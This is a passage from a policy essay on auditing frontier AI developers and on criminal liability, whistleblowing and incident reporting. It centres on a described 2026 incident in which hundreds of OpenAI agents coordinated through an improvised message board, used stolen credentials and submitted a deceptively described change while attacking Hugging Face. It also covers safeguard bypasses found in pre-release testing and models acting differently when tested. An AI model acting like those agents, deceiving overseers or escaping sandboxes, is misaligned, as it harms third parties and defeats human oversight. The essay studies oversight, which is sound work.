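Time is a more common problem. A limited audit takes at least a few weeks, but NPR reports that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so a four-month audit could finish after the model's successor has come out. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the company makes a significant change, but there is no agreed threshold for a significant change.

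They also warn that an auditor can correctly assess the part of a company she examined and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. An audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 might have found them well protected while the prototype that later did most of the damage was running internally. Testing one sandbox by itself might have been equally misleading, because the agents communicated through a server that many sandboxes shared.

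Limited and moderate audits can catch carelessness but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive its auditors. Making it a crime to lie to an auditor would give some protection against such deception, and would cost far less than the highest level of audit, which Brundage and colleagues compare to checking compliance with an arms control treaty. They estimate, very roughly, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

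### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to METR and Redwood's investigation on 29 July 2026 and at first planned for them to spend two days on its premises. The agreement listed seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether similar incidents had happened before. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that appeared in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network.

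Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, along with transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning traces. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of an agent's activity. They also spoke with nine researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. Nor could they question the prototype, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

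On their second visit, the investigators checked whether the transcripts covered all of the activity. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. Its staff had selected the transcripts by searching for particular signs of an intrusion.

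OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and found nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent. If they had left after the original two days, they would have missed most of the agents involved.

Other auditors could copy this method. To check whether a company has shown her all its security incidents, an auditor could pick alerts at random from the monitoring system and look for each one in the incident database. The check doesn't depend on the company's choice of examples, though a company that altered both records could still defeat it.

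The outsiders' discoveries are hard to separate from what OpenAI already knew, because the two investigations ran at the same time and, as OpenAI acknowledges, the outside assessment informed its own analysis. But the outsiders corrected OpenAI's first public explanation of the agents' motives, and their random check showed how much the first transcripts had left out. The public also learned more about the scale of the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the roughly 700 attackers with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

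OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld details of how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators say that, apart from the gaps they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

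OpenAI didn't have to allow any of this. Platformer points out that no American rule required it to publish so much detail.

The volume of records was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, and three people couldn't read more than a thousand transcripts in six days. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire limited audit to cost.

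The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Sol often accepted the attackers' point of view. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The reading agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out. An auditor could reduce the risk by using a model from a different developer and reading a random sample herself.

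### Testing models before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, with their developers' agreement. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could routinely get around the safeguards they examined. Other models had the same weakness, so this probably did not surprise Anthropic.

The institute later got deeper access. In 2025 OpenAI gave it versions of models without safeguards, prototypes of new safeguards, and the reasoning of a system that monitored for misuse, so that it could test protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic gave government testers similar access. After the testers found a technique that defeated its safeguards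 across many kinds of harmful request, Anthropic redesigned part of those safeguards.

These are some of the clearest cases of outsiders finding faults that a developer had missed, and the developers have not suggested that anyone needed a copy of the weights to find them. The institute has also seen agents misbehave during its own cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite its report on this unsanctioned behaviour when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

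Testing before release might never have covered OpenAI's internal prototype. Testers also mostly examine models and safeguards, so a company could ignore its security alerts and its model could still pass every test.

Reading a company's documents and questioning its staff can reveal different faults. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's follow-up questions during its review of Anthropic's earlier sabotage report helped the company notice that staff had misunderstood one another about its training methods. Those methods might have made reasoning traces harder to monitor reliably. Testing the finished model would probably not have uncovered the misunderstanding.

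### Protecting weights and secrets

Theft of a model's weights would do the most lasting damage, because a thief could remove the safeguards and run the model indefinitely. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, so copying it out would take 23 days if the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it to one megabyte a second. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. Auditors can run their tests on those machines and take away only the results.

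Trade secrets are harder to protect because a good idea for training a model can fit in one sentence. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. He had copied text from company files into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Giving auditors company laptops makes theft harder and easier to trace, but doesn't always prevent it, since Ding used a company laptop.

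Companies use several other protections:

- They can make auditors work on the premises, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood.
- They can limit the most sensitive material to a few people. Companies planning a merger often use such a "clean team", which might study both firms' prices and tell managers only whether the deal makes sense.
- They can limit how long an auditor has access and how much she can retrieve in a day.
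- They can require background checks or, for the most sensitive government work, security clearances. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the information, which could exclude good auditors.
- They can keep a log of every file an auditor opens, and hold her legally liable for a leak.

Access logs can show a company what an auditor suspects. If she opens 40 files about one failed safety test, the company can prepare its answers. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that also stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. For the same reason, an outside custodian could hold the access logs and release them only if someone suspected a leak.

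Secure enclaves could eventually protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that can test a model without showing the tester the weights or the developer the questions. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have so far tried this only with small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting AI tools summarise material too sensitive to share, but that looks like a last resort after what happened with Sol's summaries at OpenAI.

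A few auditors add little to the risk of leaks that a company already faces from its own staff. If 600 employees can read the research code, six auditors raise the number of people who could leak it by 1 per cent. The risk grows if one organisation works inside several developers and keeps its notes in one place, because a hacker could steal several companies' secrets at once. Auditors should therefore leave sensitive notes on each company's own machines.

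Gomez and colleagues consider having the company's own auditors do more of the auditing. These employees would report to the board and could see sensitive material with less risk of a leak. They would also be less independent, so Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. The internal team could handle the training recipes, for example, while the outsiders chose which of its findings to check.

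Giving auditors access to alerts, incident records, messages and interviews seems worth the risk. These would have been the most useful evidence in July. The risk from white-box tests also seems manageable if they stay on the company's premises. The case for showing auditors every detail of how a company trains its models is weaker, unless they are looking for secret training runs or checking compliance with an international agreement.

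A company could still use security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let AI auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. They would also provide a fair process for settling disputes. A company would then have to weigh keeping its secret against getting a worse audit result.

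### What access cannot settle

Even an auditor with full access has to predict how a model will behave in untested situations. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the specific test settings. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Sample size is a problem as well. If an auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failures, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below

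3 / n

If an auditor runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and with 30,000 agents, that rate would mean 30 failures. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, the auditor would need to run three million tests without a failure.

Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the agents act independently and that the tests resemble real use. In July a single agent started the main message board, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Testing them one at a time would have missed how they recruited one another. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from one model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

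Tests can still provide useful evidence. Mallen thinks there are strong signs that when current models cheat, they are not pursuing a goal that outlasts the task. That is reassuring about one of the worst dangers, although the July agents did a lot of damage while trying to pass a single test.

Auditors also have no agreed standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed accounting standards. An AI auditor can check a developer's conduct against the developer's own safety framework, which may be vague or undemanding, or against a law that mostly requires the developer to publish one. Two careful auditors with identical access could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model's safety, with no accepted way to show which of them was wrong.

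## Whether the threat of prosecution makes inspection harder

In June 1999 a petrol pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, and the leak killed two boys and a young man. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, wanted to ask the pipeline's operators what they had seen on their screens. But prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation, and several employees invoked their right to silence when the NTSB tried to interview them. The staff had good reason to worry, as three people at the company later pleaded guilty to federal crimes.

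Fear of prosecution could also keep employees from talking to an auditor inside an AI company. She can ask for any document, but she often needs an engineer to tell her which ones matter. The FRONTIER Act would nonetheless combine outside verifiers with criminal penalties. Supporters of that combination can reply that people are more likely to tell an auditor the truth if lying to her is a crime.

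### Why a company might prefer not to know

A company that tests its product for dangers creates evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that lawsuits therefore discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A victim's lawyer can use a test result to show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew it might, which can lead to punitive damages. The company can also cite its testing as proof of care, but it may decide that testing is riskier than not testing.

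Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation not to look for problems, but regulators push them to test and report. AI developers have faced little such pressure. Most of the people who understand the technology work for them, so if the developers stop looking, few others can take over.

Strict liability, which Weil favours, would only partly help, because evidence of carelessness would still increase the damages. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability could give developers a reason to publish a model's weights, which is a riskier way to release it. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's own servers, the logs may show it, but if he uses a downloaded copy, his victims may never prove which model he used. Under a negligence rule, a jury could at least hold the decision to publish the weights against the developer.

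Legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it failed to look for a harm, failed to disclose it, or employed no independent investigators. Ramakrishnan thinks these changes are worth considering but probably not enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must empower auditors, either officials or private firms, to check that they do.

He does not apply it to crimes, but it seems stronger for crimes that depend on what the defendant knew, because an accident can become an offence if the defendant had been warned. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. The letter recounts, partly from a New York Times report, that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its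 newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. In a trial for recklessness, that exchange could be the best evidence against whoever took part in it. Executives who foresee this might ask staff to raise such concerns by phone to avoid leaving a written record.

The argument that the threat of prosecution makes inspection harder is much weaker for the offences of defying an emergency order or lying to a regulator, since no test result makes a company guilty of either. Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence falls in between, because a company would need test records to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions, but the same records would show any warnings it had ignored.

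Courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids the truth as if they knew it. But in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court limited this to people who believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who cancels an expensive test because the schedule is tight would rarely meet both conditions.

### When criminal law gets people talking

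The threat of punishment has helped US investigators of price-fixing cartels, which are secret and whose members all have a reason to stay quiet. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency programme more generous, so that the first company to confess would usually escape prosecution, as would its employees if they cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The offer would have been worth little if price-fixing had carried no serious penalty.

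The lesson only partly carries over to AI. Members of a cartel know they are breaking the law, and each worries that another will confess first. An engineer with a strange test result may not know whether it matters, let alone whether anyone has committed a crime.

A law against lying to auditors can help employees refuse when a manager asks them to lie. Suppose a manager asks an engineer to tell the auditor that a monitoring tool was running all week, when it was off for two days. She can answer that she would be committing a crime, which is easier than telling her manager that he is dishonest. Corruptly obstructing a federal bank examination is already a federal crime, and bankers still talk to examiners.

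These laws punish lying and obstruction, which an honest employee can easily avoid. The Bellingham employees, however, feared that a truthful answer would convict them.

### How aviation separates reporting from punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding with air traffic control. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to TWA.

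In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting scheme. Pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, provided the FAA has not found another violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, accidents or crimes. If a report describes a crime, NASA passes it to the Justice Department with the reporter's name.

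NASA's reporting scheme works partly because American law rarely treats a pilot's honest mistake as a crime. If Congress made it a crime for an engineer to set up a sandbox carelessly, a copy of that scheme for AI would exclude many of the reports safety investigators most want to read.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of crashes. It can issue subpoenas but cannot fine or prosecute anyone. Victims who sue for damages cannot use its reports as evidence, but this rule does not apply to criminal trials. If the US attorney general decides that someone may have caused a crash by an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead in the investigation.

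A Dutch aviation case suggests that people report less when they fear prosecution. In 1998 a Delta jet at Amsterdam had to abandon its take-off because controllers had let another aircraft cross the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three controllers. Dutch air traffic control said incident reports fell by about half in the following year.

In 2001, Denmark instead adopted a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected them from punishment if they did so within 72 hours, with exceptions such as sabotage. Reports in Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Many of the new reports concerned minor events, but reports of aircraft coming too close together also roughly tripled.

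Neither case is an experiment. The numbers come from organisations that wanted legal protection for their staff, and the Danish system was also new and well publicised. Still, the changes were large and in the direction one would expect. The Danish law is especially relevant to AI because it both required people to report and protected those who did.

### What inspectors can demand from people and companies

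The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, but companies have no such right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a man had to hand over his company's records even though they might incriminate him. A law could therefore make an AI developer produce its alerts, logs and messages, however damaging they were. Much of the evidence about the July break-in consisted of such records.

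Records can also reveal a problem without anyone having to report it. Constantin reports that OpenAI ran the July events through its new monitoring tools, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This test was easier than live monitoring would be, because OpenAI knew what it was looking for.

An engineer can legally refuse to answer a federal official's questions, but she cannot lie. A private employer can usually dismiss her for refusing, and if she answers to keep her job, prosecutors can use what she says. Her answers can count as compelled, however, if the government is behind the threat of dismissal. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge found that the government had in effect outsourced an investigation to Deutsche Bank, and treated a trader's interviews with the bank's lawyers as compelled. If an AI law required developers to dismiss anyone who refused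 to talk to a government supervisor, a court might well bar prosecutors from using employees' answers against them.

Compelled answers can also taint other evidence. A British regulator made two former Rabobank traders answer questions about rigging interest rates, and a key witness at their later American trial had read their answers. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), an appeals court threw out both convictions because prosecutors could not show that the answers had not influenced the witness's testimony. An embedded auditor could taint evidence in the same way by repeating an engineer's compelled account to colleagues who later testify.

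The Fourth Amendment normally requires the government to get a warrant to search a business, though a warrant for a routine safety inspection does not require suspicion of a crime. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed police to inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because junkyards were a closely regulated industry. The inspections also had to serve a substantial public interest, be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and follow a law that limited the inspectors' discretion.

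In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court listed only four industries that it had recognised as closely regulated: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels. Frontier AI has much less history of close regulation than hotels do, so Congress should not count on the Court adding it.

That would not rule out government supervisors. Under *Patel*, officials may demand hotel records as long as the hotel can first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. An AI law could give developers the same chance and let officials seek warrants when developers refuse an inspection. Developers might also consent to inspection as a condition of a licence, though courts could limit such conditions.

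Inspectors may not use a safety inspection as a pretext for a criminal search. After a fire, for example, officials can get an administrative warrant to find out how it started. But once their main aim is to collect evidence of arson, they need a criminal warrant. An inspector who finds evidence of a crime during a genuine inspection can pass it on, as the police did in *Burger* when they found stolen vehicles. A government supervisor embedded at OpenAI could therefore report a falsified log that she noticed during routine checks, but prosecutors could not send her in to look for one.

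These limits bind the government but mostly do not apply to evaluators that a company invites in, such as METR, unless officials direct their work.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Staff may stay silent even without the threat of prosecution. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

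On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the break-in. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

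OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes a statement in which the company's research leaders praised the researchers' work and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

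The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's stated offence was repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

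Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company was entitled to investigate a leak about the design of its models. Disappearing messages made the investigation harder and removed records that might have cleared the researchers. But when a company dismisses its auditors' main contact without a written reason, his colleagues are likely to draw their own conclusions about why.

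The dismissals at OpenAI apparently made staff afraid to speak openly. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Balesni wrote that they feared searches of their own phones, according to CNBC. Both men have an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible. In a letter to OpenAI quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the researchers warned that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

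Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. If the rules named an approved messaging system and listed the subjects that staff could discuss freely, an engineer would know when she was safe, and a company could prove a real breach.

Trade-secret law adds some criminal risk. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime, but since 2016 federal law has protected people who disclose one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who tells a government supervisor about a dangerous but legal experiment may fall outside that protection, and an engineer who tells METR probably does too.

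### Whistleblower protection in Congress

Most American laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers cover reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would also protect people who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

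California's SB 53 has a stricter test than Grassley's. It protects warnings about danger only when the risk is catastrophic, on roughly the scale that the FRONTIER Act uses. An engineer who had reported the agents' message board in June would probably have failed SB 53's test but might have met Grassley's.

Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. In the House, a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals includes support for whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any of these measures that Congress does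 not pass by January will lapse.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no whistleblower protection, although the longer draft it was based on did. The omission is odd, because the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An engineer could use that channel and still lose her job for it. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the bill and would expand incident reporting. That revision would be a good time to restore the protection.

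Grassley's bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can investigate, so it is unclear whether a report to a private evaluator would be protected. If Congress wants staff to talk to embedded evaluators, it should add evaluators to that list.

Whistleblowers who are protected from their employers can also still be prosecuted. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told American officials how the bank helped clients evade tax. He went to prison for his part in it, and in 2012 the Internal Revenue Service paid him a reward of $104 million.

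### An engineer with an alarming test result

Suppose an engineer tests a sandbox she set up and finds that agents can escape from it. Nobody else has noticed the result. She would pay $2 million to avoid prosecution and $1 million to avoid losing her job.

The probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate how the rules interact. If an employee tells the embedded auditor about a faulty sandbox, she faces a 1 per cent chance of prosecution over the fault and a 10 per cent chance of dismissal. If she stays silent, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the fault does serious harm and leads to her prosecution. If concealment were a crime, her chance of prosecution for staying silent would rise to 10 per cent, because the company's logs still contain evidence of the fault.

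| Rule | Expected cost to her of telling | Expected cost to her of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No immunity | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Immunity for prompt reports | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Crime of concealment, without immunity | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| Crime of concealment, with immunity and job protection that cuts the risk of dismissal to 2 per cent | $20,000 | $200,000 |

The table leaves out what the engineer gains by telling the auditor, who may get the sandbox fixed before it hurts anyone. Many engineers would speak up for that reason alone, so the rules matter most for those who hesitate.

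Immunity alone does little for the employee, because she has more to fear from her employer than from a prosecutor. It would matter more if she had already ignored an earlier warning. With a 10 per cent chance of prosecution, speaking up would cost her $300,000 without immunity and $100,000 with it.

Making concealment a crime makes it cheaper for her to report a bad result than to hide it, but it also makes her less willing to run the test. Suppose the test has a one in five chance of an alarming result, and she would then choose the cheaper option. Running it costs her an expected $2,000 under either of the first two rules, $24,000 under the third and $4,000 under the fourth. This is Ramakrishnan's problem for an individual. The law could reduce it by requiring companies to run certain tests, so that she could not choose to skip them.

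An engineer who fears prosecution might report everything to be safe. If 500 engineers each reported two doubtful results a week, each auditor on a team of 20 would get 50 reports a week. To prevent this, the crime would have to be limited to knowingly hiding results that a clear rule identified, such as any escape from a sandbox.

The Fifth Amendment probably would not prevent the government from requiring engineers to report sandbox escapes. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made drivers stop after an accident and give their names. Four of the five justices in the majority stressed that the law applied to all drivers and not to a group suspected of crime. A duty to report sandbox escapes would likewise apply to all engineers, but a duty to explain whose carelessness caused them would be harder to defend.

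### Keeping safety interviews away from prosecutors

Congress has made concealment a crime before while giving some people a way to avoid punishment. In 2000, after faulty Firestone tyres had contributed to many deaths, it set a maximum of 15 years in prison for misleading the vehicle safety regulator about defects that kill or seriously injure people. The law spares some people who correct a false or missing report within a reasonable time. It is hard to say whether this exemption has encouraged anyone to come forward. When prosecutors charged General Motors in 2015 with hiding a deadly ignition fault, they relied on older laws and charged no individuals.

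An AI law could bar prosecutors from using an engineer's statements to an auditor against her unless she had lied. They could still prosecute her for what she did, using the company's logs, alerts and messages. They would lose fairly little, since a company cannot refuse to hand over its records. The company would get no immunity.

To make this work, the supervisors would have to keep their interview notes away from prosecutors, or risk another *Allen*. American tax audits offer a partial model, since an auditor who finds firm signs of fraud must stop and refer the case to criminal investigators. At an AI company, the safety work could not stop, because the dangerous model might still be running. A second group of supervisors would have to continue the safety work while the first handed over its records.

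Reports of urgent danger need a different route. If an engineer says that AI agents are breaking into a hospital at that moment, the supervisor should call the Commerce Department and the hospital immediately. Immunity need not delay those calls, because it limits how prosecutors can use the engineer's statement but doesn't stop the department or the hospital from acting on it.

Congress could also create an accident investigator for AI, modeled on the NTSB, with subpoena power but no power to punish. It would need its own statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to study major hacks, had neither a statute nor subpoena power. The department dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

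Confidentiality would be harder to guarantee in frontier AI than in aviation. If NASA removes the name from a report about a near miss, thousands of pilots might have written it. There are so few frontier developers that a report about one unusual test could point to a team of six people. Anonymity would give them little protection, so they would need legal protection that applied even if others guessed who they were.
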